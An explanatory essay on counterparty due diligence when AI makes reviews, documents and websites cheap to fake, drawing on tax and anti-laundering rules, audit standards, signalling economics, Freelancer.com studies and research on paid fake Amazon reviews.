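# Due diligence when reviews, news and filings can be mass-produced with AI

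## What due diligence checks and what has become cheap to fake

Due diligence means checking a company or individual, called the counterparty, before handing over money, access or trust. Banks do it before opening an account, investors before buying a business, and online marketplaces before letting a stranger sell. Much of what a checker can learn comes from the open web or the counterparty's own files, and generative AI has made both kinds of material cheap to produce in bulk.

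In an ordinary case, a British wholesaler of digital cameras gets an offer from a supplier it has never dealt with, for a large batch at a good price, delivered this week. Before paying, the wholesaler needs to know whether the supplier exists, who controls it, whether it does what it claims (here, whether it owns cameras and can ship them), and whether it has harmed anybody before. Checks on a bank customer or a takeover target go much deeper, but they cover the same four questions.

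The wholesaler could lose more than the price of the cameras. Consumer electronics attract missing trader fraud, in which a business charges value added tax (VAT) on a sale and disappears without paying it to the state. HMRC, the British tax authority, warns buyers of such goods in *Joint and several liability for unpaid VAT (VAT Notice 726)* that they may have to pay the missing tax if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that it would go unpaid. Its officers work from a list of questions, *VIT12400*, which includes how the buyer knew that the supplier existed, whether anyone had visited its premises, and how the buyer knew that it could deliver.

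HMRC also lists the checks that firms described to it in 2003, when the rules were new. They collected copies of the certificates of incorporation and VAT registration, and confirmed the VAT details with HMRC. They asked for a letter of introduction on headed paper and for signed trade references. They bought a credit check, insisted on dealing with a senior officer, visited the premises if they could, and checked whether payment would go to a third party's bank account. They compared the supplier's details with its website, its letterhead and the phone company's landline records.

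Anyone using that list today has to separate the items that come from the supplier from those that don't. With an AI model and an hour, a supplier can make passable certificates, references, letterhead, a letter and a website for a business that has never sold a camera. The VAT confirmation, the credit check, the landline record and the visit depend on HMRC, a credit agency, a phone company, or the wholesaler's own employee going to the address.

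A sham is a counterparty that is not what it claims to be. The camera supplier could be a properly registered company with a real director and bank account, and still be a sham because it has no cameras. Synthetic evidence means reviews, articles, documents, profiles or records produced to support a false claim. It is now often made with AI, but a reference typed by the supplier's cousin also counts.

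HMRC refuses to turn its examples into a definitive checklist because, it says, fraudsters would make sure they satisfied it. Fraud has already changed since the 2003 rules, which let HMRC presume suspicion when a buyer had paid less than the market price. Fraud at the time pushed prices down along the supply chain, but HMRC concedes that low prices may no longer appear in more recent chains.

### Who does the checking

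Investigators, auditors and platforms do most of this work, under different duties and with different views of the same counterparty.

An investigator examines a counterparty from outside, on behalf of whoever is about to deal with it. Investigators include a bank's compliance staff, an acquirer's lawyers, private firms that sell background checks, and the wholesaler's purchasing manager, who does the job for an afternoon. A private firm owes its client whatever the contract specifies. Banks have stricter duties, because most countries write their rules to fit the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. Its rule on customers, which its Caribbean sister body reproduces as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, requires a bank to verify the customer's identity from "reliable, independent" sources, identify the beneficial owner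 (the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer), understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep checking whether the transactions fit. For one-off transactions, the duty normally starts at 15,000 dollars or euros, or at any amount if the bank suspects laundering.

Investigators usually cannot open a counterparty's books, but they can check its story against a range of sources, such as a former employee, a landlord, or a registry in another country.

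Auditors can read a company's ledgers and contracts, watch staff count the stock, and write to its bank. They then sign a published opinion, a kind of assurance report, on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for evidence in *AS 1105*, which ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above the company's internal records, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through someone else, and originals above copies. But auditors answer a narrower question than the wholesaler's, because a company with accurate accounts can still treat its customers badly. Many small suppliers also have no auditor.

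Under the same standard, the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and they have to do more only if something indicates that a document may be false. This worked tolerably well when forgeries usually had visible flaws, but a flawless fake invoice gives the auditor no such indication. A newer paragraph partly addresses this problem. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to establish where a company got any outside information it provides electronically, and either to test whether the company altered the information or to test the controls around it.

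Platforms are the marketplaces and review sites where counterparties trade and build reputations. US law requires a marketplace to identify a seller once the seller passes 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue on its site within twelve months. The law does not impose these requirements below that threshold. According to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, the marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank account, tax number and working contact details, and ten more to verify them. It may presume that the information in a valid government tax document is correct, and it must suspend sellers who do not comply.

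European Union law requires checks earlier, before the trader's first sale. According to *The Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish consumer regulator CCPC, the marketplace must hold the trader's contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment account details and trade register number, and must make "best efforts" to assess whether they are reliable. Small platforms are exempt. Under the article's wording, reproduced in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* by the compliance firm Prighter, the marketplace can either consult a free official database or ask the trader for supporting documents from reliable sources. Only the database check gives the marketplace information that the trader did not hand over.

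Every business that publishes consumer reviews in Britain must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, including a published policy and regular risk assessments, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's note *CMA launches first investigations into fake and misleading reviews* (2026).

A platform's staff can use its logs to look up which accounts bought a product, when those accounts opened, how they paid and what else they reviewed, across thousands of sellers at once. An outside investigator reading the same reviews sees only the star ratings and text. However, the platform's staff know very little about what a seller does elsewhere.

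### Where the evidence comes from

All three use evidence from the same few producers, and the useful question about each producer is how a sham might get its own claims into that evidence.

| Producer | What a checker typically gets | How a sham's claims get in |
|---|---|---|
| The counterparty | Website, invoices, certificates, references, photographs, staff profiles | The sham writes them |
| The public | Customer reviews, forum posts, complaints | The sham poses as customers or pays them |
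| The press | News reports, trade articles, interviews | Press releases, paid articles, imitation news sites |
| Official registers | Incorporation, directors, tax registration, court records | False particulars, where the registrar accepts what people file |
| Auditors | Opinions on accounts, reports on controls | The sham deceives the auditor or invents the report |
| Banks | Balances, payment records, confirmation letters | The sham alters a copy on its way to the checker |

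Who sends a document matters more than whose letterhead it carries. A bank statement that the camera supplier attaches to an email is evidence from the supplier, so it belongs in the first row of the table. It belongs in the last row only if the bank sends it directly to the wholesaler. The same goes for a trade reference that the supplier forwards, supposedly signed by a satisfied customer.

The producers also copy one another. A trade journalist rewrites a press release, a blogger summarises the article, and an AI search tool summarises the blog, so the investigator finds one claim by the counterparty in four places. This is a serious weakness for the fourth question, whether the counterparty has harmed others, because the usual method is adverse media screening, which means searching news and the web for reports of wrongdoing. Castro (2024), writing for the anti-corruption organisation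 Transparency International in *Fake news, corruption and compliance in the private sector*, notes that companies' compliance work depends heavily on such open sources and that their openness exposes them to disinformation.

### What AI changed and what it left alone

Someone faking two hundred reviews by hand had to spend days writing them or write ten and recycle them, which left repetition for a checker to find. With a language model, the same person can produce two hundred distinct reviews with almost no effort. Forgers working by hand also make mistakes across related documents, such as a quantity on a packing list or a date in an email thread that doesn't match the other papers, and looking for these mistakes has always been a good part of an investigator's job. A model that drafts all the documents together can keep the details consistent. Fluent writing also used to suggest that the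 writer had some education and had taken some trouble, but it no longer does.

FCA's *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026*, from the British financial regulator, describes a scenario in which a swarm of AI agents creates thousands of reviews, social media interactions and support tickets that vouch for a shell company. FATF's *Horizon Scan Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) describes virtual suppliers with websites, product catalogues, shipping documents and correspondence between people who do not exist. In Norfolk Chambers of Commerce's *AI Makes It Easier to Fake Trust*, a private investigator says a professional online presence takes an afternoon to create. Anyone with a subscription to the tools can confirm that they can do these things, but the three sources are poor evidence of how often it happens. The FCA explicitly says its scenarios are plausible but not predictions,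 the FATF calls its virtual suppliers "conceivable", and the investigator has a commercial interest in the subject because he or she sells background checks.

When reviews, news and filings can be mass-produced, a large number of them should no longer reassure a checker. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors already cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by gathering more of the same type. Few people choosing a supplier apply this rule to customer reviews, and eight hundred good reviews still seem more convincing than eighty.

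AI has left some things about as hard to fake as before. It can generate a bank statement, but it cannot put money in the account. If it generates a picture of a warehouse that doesn't exist, the wholesaler's employee can still discover this by driving to the address. But many checks accept documents or pictures as evidence. The FATF reports a case in which a bank, suspicious of a company's transactions, asked for photographs of its premises. Software found that the background of the storefront and interior closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. The bank caught the company because somebody had reused an image, and a freshly generated one might have passed that test.

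Past dates are the third thing that AI cannot supply. Nobody can now register a company with a 2009 date, but a fraudster can buy one that old. HMRC's *Due diligence when making customs declarations* lists among its warning signs established companies that have recently passed to new owners with no background in the sector. A fraudster can also create a company and wait. *When Anyone Can Be Anyone*, an opinion piece from ACAMS, an association of compliance professionals, describes invented businesses that pass the first checks, build up a plausible transaction history and only then commit the fraud. Waiting takes time even if software does the tedious work, and this burden, which the next section calls the forging cost, is what gives an old date its value as evidence.

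Recommendation 10 includes both sorts of check. For risky customers, it suggests searching public databases and the internet, and requiring the first payment to come from an account in the customer's own name at another regulated bank. AI has weakened internet searches far more than the payment check, but it has weakened both. The FATF reports that criminals have opened bank accounts using identities assembled from stolen documents and deepfaked faces.

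Forgery is older than AI. The firms that HMRC consulted in 2003 were asking for signed references and headed letters, and HMRC was already warning of suppliers whose goods might not exist. In 2018, before chatbots could have written it, a forged US Department of Defense memo lowered the share prices of two technology companies, as Castro recounts. So a case of faked reviews, invoices or references, even a recent one, is evidence about AI only if there is proof that a model made the fake. Otherwise, the evidence would have to be a change over time in how many fakes there are, what they cost or how many get past a checker.

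### Two ways to get it wrong

Most writing on the subject focuses on sham firms that look genuine. Mistaking an honest firm for a sham also does harm, and AI makes this mistake more likely in two ways.

Castro describes disinformation as a paid service in which suppliers of invented social media identities use fake reviews, testimonials and news stories to build up or ruin a reputation. She cites a 2023 Bank of America estimate that the service costs from under $100 to $100,000. Any technique that makes praise cheap to fake does the same for accusations, which a competitor has an obvious motive to buy.

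Honest firms can also be turned away without anyone targeting them. In *VATF74000*, HMRC, the UK tax authority, tells its staff that a buyer must act on what its checks reveal, such as that a supplier has traded for only a very short time, has a poor credit rating or made contact unexpectedly. These are sound warning signs, but they also fit many honest start-ups in their first year. Such a firm could once reassure a wholesaler with a decent website, a few good references and some early reviews. Any sham firm can now produce these too, so a careful wholesaler will give them little weight. Banks have less discretion, because under Recommendation 10 a bank that cannot complete its checks must refuse the account and should consider reporting the customer as suspicious.

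A wholesaler that pays a sham supplier for cameras that never arrive finds out within weeks and tightens its checks. If it turns away a good supplier, it never learns of the mistake, so nothing pushes it to loosen the checks again. The rejected supplier has little recourse. European law lets a trader suspended by a marketplace complain through the marketplace's own system, but a supplier whose email goes unanswered has nobody to complain to.

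## Weighing evidence by what it costs to fake

Once plenty of shams have good reviews, the camera wholesaler needs a way to work out how much a good review is still worth. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the counterparty is genuine than if it is a sham. The wholesaler starts with the odds that the supplier is genuine, as they stood before it looked at the evidence, and multiplies them by the ratio:

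odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new information arrives, written in odds.

Take some invented figures. Nine in ten of the suppliers who write to the wholesaler are genuine, so the odds start at 9 to 1. Good reviews exist for 60% of genuine firms but only 5% of shams, because faking them takes work. The ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12, which lifts the odds to 108 to 1. Then fakes become cheap, and half of all shams have good reviews. The ratio drops to 1.2 and the odds reach only 10.8 to 1. For every thousand suppliers, the figures look like this:

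| | Genuine firms with good reviews | Shams with good reviews | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a well-reviewed firm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are expensive | 540 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 12 | 99.1% |
| Fakes are cheap | 540 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 1.2 | 91.5% |

The wholesaler was already 90% sure before it read any reviews, so in the lower row the reviews have told it almost nothing.

The difference between 99.1% and 91.5% has a large effect on the wholesaler's profit. Suppose the cameras cost £30,000 and the wholesaler expects to clear £3,000 when it resells them. One sham wipes out the profit on ten good deals, so the wholesaler needs odds better than 10 to 1 to come out ahead. At 108 to 1, its average profit is about £2,700 per deal. At 10.8 to 1, it is about £200, and if the wholesaler's guess at the starting odds was slightly too optimistic, it would lose money on average.

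A lack of good reviews also becomes weaker evidence when fakes are cheap. When fakes were expensive, 40% of genuine firms and 95% of shams had no good reviews, so the odds that a firm without them was genuine fell from 9 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1. With cheap fakes, the odds fall only to 7.2 to 1. A wholesaler should therefore count a lack of good reviews against a start-up less than before, though 7.2 to 1 is still too low for this deal.

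Nobody knows exactly what percentage of genuine firms have a given document, or what percentage of shams can produce it. But the ratio of the first percentage to the second has a ceiling that depends only on the shams. Even if every genuine firm has the document, the ratio cannot exceed 2 when half of shams can produce it, but it can reach 1,000 when only one sham in a thousand can. It is therefore more useful to ask how many shams could get a document than whether a genuine firm would have it, which is what most people ask.

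### Several items from one hand

Ratios multiply only when the items are independent. Suppose a trade reference turns up for half of genuine firms and a tenth of shams, a ratio of 5. Two references from unconnected customers give 5 × 5 = 25, which raises odds of 9 to 1 that the firm is genuine to 225 to 1. If the same person wrote both, the second would have come with the first whether or not the firm was genuine. Its own ratio is then 1, so the combined ratio is 5 and the odds rise only to 45 to 1. A trade article based on a press release likewise counts only for what the journalist found out independently.

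When reviews are easy to fake, it would take fourteen independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, to match the ratio of 12 that reviews used to have. A few hundred reviews that one person generated in an afternoon count as one item. A checker who can't tell how many people wrote a set of reviews should assume few did.

### When a sham will forge

The share of shams that hold a given piece of evidence depends on whether faking it pays. A sham that acts on its own interest will forge when

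rise in its chance of acceptance × gain from acceptance > forging cost + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance that somebody catches the forgery times what the sham would then lose.

To continue with invented numbers, a sham hopes to pocket the wholesaler's £30,000. Good reviews would raise its chance of getting the order from 10% to 30%, so they are worth 20% of £30,000, or £6,000. Put the expected penalty at £500. If a convincing set of reviews costs £7,000, the sham won't bother, and if it costs £300, it will. (For reviews, the price of the accounts that post them often sets this cost.)

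The threat of a penalty mostly deters firms that exaggerate but mean to stay in business. A business that plans to vanish has no reputation to lose and may have no assets that a court could reach.

A forger can also spread the cost of a fake over everyone who sees it. The reviews cost £7,000, which is more than the forger could gain by deceiving one wholesaler, but four wholesalers will read the same page, and deceiving all of them is worth £24,000. A forged letter to one bank has to recover its whole cost from that bank. Public evidence is therefore more attractive to fake than private evidence that costs the same to forge.

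A checker can also lower the left side of the inequality. If the wholesaler starts with a £2,000 trial order, the reviews are worth £400 to the sham, less than the £800 that even the cheap set costs with the penalty included. The sham could deliver the trial order honestly and disappear with the money for the next one, but it would have to obtain real cameras for the first.

Giving reviews less weight also makes them less worth faking. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) reviews a result by the economists Frankel and Kartik that a decision maker gains by committing in advance to give manipulable data less weight than it seems to deserve. A bank or marketplace can gain this way because its policy affects whether thousands of applicants find faking worthwhile. A single wholesaler's policy doesn't have this effect, because a sham business will fake its reviews for all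 the other buyers anyway.

### Why cheapness alone does not ruin a signal

The economics behind this dates back at least to *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which Spence asked how an employer can learn anything from what applicants choose to show, when good and bad applicants alike want the job. He argued that a signal separates them only if it costs the worse applicant more. If it costs both the same, both will send it or neither will. Cost here includes time and unpleasantness as well as money.

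In his worked example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the less able *y* and the able only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everybody else. The less able won't get that much education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** must be above 1. The able will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly.

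AI changes these costs. If the less able can get education for 0.6*y* while the able still pay *y*/2, the bar must exceed 1.67. An able worker who could once prove her ability for a little over 0.5 must then spend more than 0.83 to convey the same information. If the less able also pay *y*/2, no bar works, because any level worth reaching for one group is worth reaching for the other.

If a new tool cuts the cost of a signal to a tenth for both genuine and sham firms, the signal still works if the checker demands ten times as much of it. It stops working when it no longer costs a sham more than a genuine firm. In due diligence, the checker often can't raise the standard to match the lower cost. For example, a sham camera dealer can build any website a genuine one can. A warehouse full of cameras is better evidence, because a genuine dealer already has one and can show it at almost no extra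 cost.

Spence also noted that a signal may work for one quality and not for another. For example, a good website is decent evidence that somebody can make websites, but it may not be evidence of the company's other qualities.

Michael Spence used "index" for things a job applicant cannot alter at will, such as age, and "signal" for things the applicant can alter. The distinction is less clear for companies. People buy and sell old companies, so an early date on a certificate of incorporation is a signal with a market price, even though it looks like an index.

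### What happened on Freelancer.com

The best measurements of what happens when a signal becomes easy to fake come from hiring. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a short written proposal. The paper covers about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications, and splits the data at the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

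Galdin and Silbert measured how tailored each application was by having a language model grade the proposal against the job post on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details or understood what the job was for. The other four covered general qualities such as relevant skills and clear English. They gave the tailoring questions double weight, and gave no tailoring points to proposals that workers had copied almost whole from their earlier ones. The final scale runs from 0 to 18. On a sample that people also graded, the model disagreed with a human reader no more than two human readers disagreed with each other.

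Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on the scale improved an application's chances as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers valued the tailoring, but the general questions made no detectable difference. By the period after March 2024, the same increase in score was equivalent to bidding only about $15 less, while average scores had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and to 11.9 among applications written with the site's own AI tool.

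Employers had good reason to pay less for tailored proposals. Before ChatGPT, hired workers with better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but afterwards the relationship practically disappeared. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a good result, but employers can't see it, and proposals written with the AI tool tended to score lower on tailoring when workers spent more time on them. One weakness is that Galdin and Silbert could observe results only for workers who were hired. Employers in 2024 still valued tailoring at $15, even though it no longer predicted the outcome.

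The most quoted claim from the paper comes from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then made writing effortless in the model, so that proposals carried no information. Simulated employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed those changes. The simulation holds everything else in the market fixed, and its proposals carry no information, whereas the real employers still gave proposals some weight.

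In the estimated model, able workers tend to cost more, so employers who can't recognise ability shift towards low bids. Able but expensive workers lose the most, at 24%. A good supplier that isn't the cheapest probably faces a similar problem.

### Did employers find something better?

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) looked at what employers did, using 5.8 million bids on the same website from January to September 2023. The website launched an AI writing tool that April, but only for workers on certain membership plans, so the study could compare workers with and without access. Employers could not see who had used the tool. The study measured tailoring by how much the distinctive words in each letter overlapped with those in the job post.

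Workers who had written the most generic letters gained most from the tool. After its launch, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and a job offer disappeared. Over the same months, employers deciding whom to contact gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarises the volume and quality of past reviews on the site. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the estimated value of reputation also rose, from about $28 per standard deviation before ChatGPT to about $46 by 2024.

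Employers also gave less weight to letters that workers had written without the tool. The link between tailoring and replies fell by 70% for AI-assisted letters and by 36% for the rest. We would expect this from the likelihood ratio, since an employer who can't tell the two apart has to discount both. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by about half, and newcomers by a little over a quarter, so a sham would probably do better with inexperienced buyers.

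Cui and colleagues found no change in how often employers filled jobs, how often workers completed them, or how much they bid. This can be reconciled with the simulated fall in quality, because a worse worker can still complete a job and six months is a short time. The two studies disagree more about how good a substitute reputation is. In Galdin and Silbert's model, everything an employer could see about a worker's record and background explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers relying on it could barely tell workers apart by ability. The stable completion rates are mild evidence that employers could judge workers better than the model implies.

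### Theories written with AI in mind

Two recent papers adapt Spence's argument to a world where anyone can buy part of the signal. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, workers can buy output that looks exactly like their own. The market can still tell strong workers from weak ones, but purchases by weaker workers raise the output needed to stand out. The strongest workers, who buy nothing, may therefore have to work harder than before AI existed. The 0.5 and 0.83 in the example above show the same effect in a simpler setting. As the price of AI output approaches zero, the market can no longer tell workers apart, because proving one's ability stops being worth anything.

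Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, adds a second kind of evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, and calls it a hard signal. The checker's capacity limits how much of it anyone can supply. Stronger applicants who want to stand out do best to use hard evidence up to that limit and polished documents only to make up the rest. With enough capacity, they need no polished documents. With too little, they may stop trying to stand out and submit the same thing as everyone else, because the burden of producing the extra documents would exceed the benefit of being recognized.

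Vaccari also constructs cases in which more verification leaves the checker knowing less. Because strong applicants now need less help, the AI provider switches to serving weak ones, whose documents then match those of the strong. This result depends on a single provider setting its prices and features around the checker's capacity, so a wholesaler deciding whether to visit a warehouse can ignore it.

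### From job applicants to firms

None of these workers were shams in the sense used here, since even a mediocre programmer with an AI-written proposal means to do the job. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) comes closer to due diligence because its experiments covered start-up investing as well as hiring. It estimates that giving ChatGPT to the people making the pitch lowered evaluators' accuracy by 4 to 9%. But accuracy rose when the people pitching came from non-English-speaking countries, presumably because poor English had been hiding good ideas. An honest foreign supplier may benefit in the same way.

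*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* estimates that borrowers' use of AI writing raises lenders' false positive rate by 8.3 percentage points, more than doubling it, if lenders don't change how they make decisions. The harm is smaller when lenders adapt.

The loss of value in persuasive writing seems to carry over from jobs to firms, but most of the figures do not. Employers in Galdin and Silbert's simulation ended up about as well off, because the weaker workers they hired were also cheaper. A wholesaler who pays for cameras that don't exist has no lower price to offset the loss. A sham firm also gains the whole payment from one acceptance, so it is willing to spend far more on forgery than a freelancer would spend to win a $150 job.

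The recovery is the finding that applies least to due diligence. Freelancer.com's employers could turn to reputations that the site had compiled from jobs arranged and paid for through its own system. To fake that record, a worker would need accomplices to post jobs and send real money. An investigator who gives up on a supplier's letters and turns to its reputation on the open web is replacing one easily faked source with another. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be worse in markets with fewer credible alternatives. Unlike the camera wholesaler, a marketplace with its own sales records is in much the same position as Freelancer.com.

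Relying on a solid track record, where one exists, puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show that when applicants with similar records differ widely in their skill at polishing submissions, the best hiring rule is close to choosing on the record alone. They recover part of the resulting loss with two tracks. Applicants with strong records get in directly, and some whom the record would exclude can get in through their submissions. For a wholesaler, the second track could be the small trial order, which a start-up with real cameras can fill at little cost.

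## What fake customer reviews cost and earn

About 70% of consumers give online reviews a lot of weight when they buy, according to surveys that Osborne (2026) cites in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project. Sellers can buy better reviews, and they do it openly enough that researchers have measured the price and the payoff.

### How sellers buy reviews

Most of the evidence comes from Amazon. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers in private Facebook groups. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants joined the groups, chose posts more or less at random, found each product on Amazon, and recorded when the seller started and stopped asking for reviews.

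The seller posts a picture of the product in a group with a phrase such as "need reviews", and a group member replies by private message. Sellers accept only people in the United States whose Amazon accounts already have reviews. They send search words instead of a link, so that the reviewer finds the product as an ordinary shopper would and the fraud is harder for Amazon to detect. The reviewer pays full price, posts a five-star review and sends proof, and the seller then refunds the money through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee added. The reviewer keeps the product, which is most of the compensation. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15.

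Amazon labels the fake review a "verified purchase" because the reviewer's account did buy the product. Sellers also encourage long reviews with photographs. Reviewers often post without opening the box, according to *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, slides presented at the FTC (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023).

Between March and October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 of these Facebook groups on an average day, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them. Gandhi and Hollenbeck crudely estimate from such numbers that up to 4.5 million products a year could be involved.

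The products looked respectable. Half of them already had at least 45 reviews when the researchers first saw the seller recruiting fake reviewers, and their average rating was 4.4 stars, higher than their competitors'. Only 94 of the 1,500 had been on Amazon for less than a month, though almost none came from a well-known brand.

When a product's fake review campaign began, the average rating of that week's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Weekly sales rose from about 16 to 20 units. The increase in rating started to fade after roughly two weeks, but the product climbed in Amazon's search results and mostly kept its higher position for at least two months.

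Some of the four extra sales a week were the reviewers' own purchases, and sellers cut prices and bought more advertising in the same weeks, so the before-and-after figures don't prove that the reviews caused the rise. But Amazon briefly but sharply changed its review deletion policy during the study, and He and colleagues used that change to show that rating manipulation itself has a large effect on sales.

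After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, sales declined and ratings fell below their level at the start of the campaign. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Products that had been on Amazon for fewer than 60 days did worst, and two months later more than a fifth of their ratings were one-star.

### What it costs to move a rating

Take a listing with 45 reviews that average 4.3 stars, on a site that displays a plain average. To reach 4.5 it needs *n* five-star reviews, where

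(45 × 4.3 + 5*n*) / (45 + *n*) = 4.5

so *n* is 18. The average product in the Amazon sample cost $33, so the seller refunds 18 × $33 = $594. (A few expensive products pull the average up. At the median price of $24 the refunds come to $432.)

The seller gets much of this back, because Amazon pays it for the 18 sales. Gandhi and Hollenbeck work out what remains:

cost of one fake review = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission)

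They put the tax at 6.56%, the PayPal fee at 2.9% and the commission at 8% for some categories and 15% for others. With the 8% commission, the three come to about 17.5% of the price, or $5.80 on a $33 product. If the product costs 60% of its price to make, each fake review costs the seller about $26 and all 18 cost about $460.

Other sites require only an account with a verified phone number. An account costs about 10 cents with a British number and 26 cents with an American one (a later section covers these prices), so 18 cost about $1.80 or $4.68. These totals exclude the cost of ageing the accounts and getting past the site's filters, which can be much larger.

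Moving from 4.3 to 4.5 always takes four fakes for every ten existing reviews, so the cost grows with the size of the listing:

| Existing reviews | Five-star fakes needed | Refunds where a purchase is required | Seller's net cost there | Accounts alone where a phone number is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18 | $594 | about $460 | $1.80 to $4.68 |
| 450 | 180 | $5,940 | about $4,600 | $18 to $47 |

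AI cuts the cost of fake reviews far more on a site that asks only for a phone number than on Amazon. If a person needs ten minutes to write a passable review and would want $15 an hour, the text is worth $2.50 per review, or $45 for the set of 18. On Amazon, the reviewer writes the text as part of the deal, and even if an AI model wrote it for nothing, the seller would still have to give away 18 products and pay the tax and fees. On the site that asks only for a phone number, writing used to make up more than 90% of the basic cost, and now only the cost of the accounts is left.

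A case in Singapore is a useful check on the second figure, since nobody sells a set of reviews for $2. In September 2026 the country's competition and consumer commission announced action against a man who had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes how he used generative AI to vary the style of the reviews and add local details and small imperfections. A dashboard drew on each client's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews to produce new ones. Packages cost $139 to $219, apparently in Singapore dollars. He still had to recruit people through Telegram and pay them to post. So the clients were probably paying mostly for the posting and his profit, and the posting is the part that a site's controls can make more expensive.

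### Do better sellers buy more reviews?

If the best products bought the most fake reviews, a high rating would still point to a good product, and fake reviews would work like advertising. The economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in *Strategic manipulation of internet opinion forums* (2006) that this can happen if each improvement in the rating raises sales by more than the last. A good product then gains more from an extra push than a poor one does, so its seller spends more on manipulation, and the gap between the two ratings widens. This condition is plausible because search results favour high ratings. Others have reached similar conclusions by arguing that a good product gains repeat customers and genuine praise from the sales that fake reviews bring in, while a bad one doesn't.

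The evidence from Amazon is mostly against the idea that fake reviews help good new products get started. Among products that bought fake reviews, the youngest had the sharpest rise in one-star reviews. If the idea were right, these products should have kept their ratings once real customers arrived, and the youngest should have benefited most.

A one-star review may mean that a product was ordinary rather than bad. Customers may leave one because the product fell short of an inflated rating, or to drag the average back down. He and colleagues accept that ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, but they point out that buyers are harmed either way, because they paid too much or bought a worse product than they could have.

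The cost of a fake review also works against Dellarocas's conclusion. Each extra genuine sale earns the seller the price minus the production cost and Amazon's commission, so a fake review pays for itself after

(cost of one fake review) / (profit on one genuine sale)

extra sales. Gandhi and Hollenbeck compare two products that both sell for $25. One costs $15 to make and the other, a better one, costs $20. The cheaper product needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for a fake review and the better one needs 8.1.

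By the same rough calculation, if the product in the $33 listing costs $20 to make, the seller needs about 45 extra sales to cover the cost of its 18 fake reviews. At four extra sales a week, that would take 11 weeks, and the rise in sales probably doesn't last that long. If the product costs $11 to make, the seller needs about 16 extra sales, which would take four weeks. Buying fake reviews therefore suits products that are cheap to make relative to their price.

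Paying for reviews can attract good sellers when the review discloses the payment, the reviewer earns the same for one star as for five, and the seller can't choose the reviewer. On Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, the better sellers were the ones who joined such a scheme, according to research that Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) discuss in a draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust*. Sellers with bad products have less reason to join because they would be paying for bad reviews.

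Nearly all of this evidence is about products. Firms that buy reviews of themselves may be ordinary businesses. The 45 Singapore businesses that admitted buying them included funeral companies, hair studios, security firms and restaurants. They had to display apologies at their premises, so they evidently had physical locations. Osborne also notes that honest sellers are tempted to buy reviews because their competitors do. Proof that a firm has bought reviews is good evidence that it deceives its customers, but much weaker evidence that it is a sham.

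### What buyers lose

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 10,000 people in Britain, run to find out how much fake reviews cost shoppers. Each participant picked a product category, browsed an imitation of Amazon, and chose one of five products with the same price. One product was worse than the rest, one was better, and three were average. Some groups saw fake positive reviews on the worst product, and a control group saw none.

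The fake reviews led more people to choose poor products, at a cost of about 12 cents for each dollar spent. They had less effect on people who distrust reviews and more on people who often shop online. A short lesson about fake reviews beforehand cut the loss by 44%.

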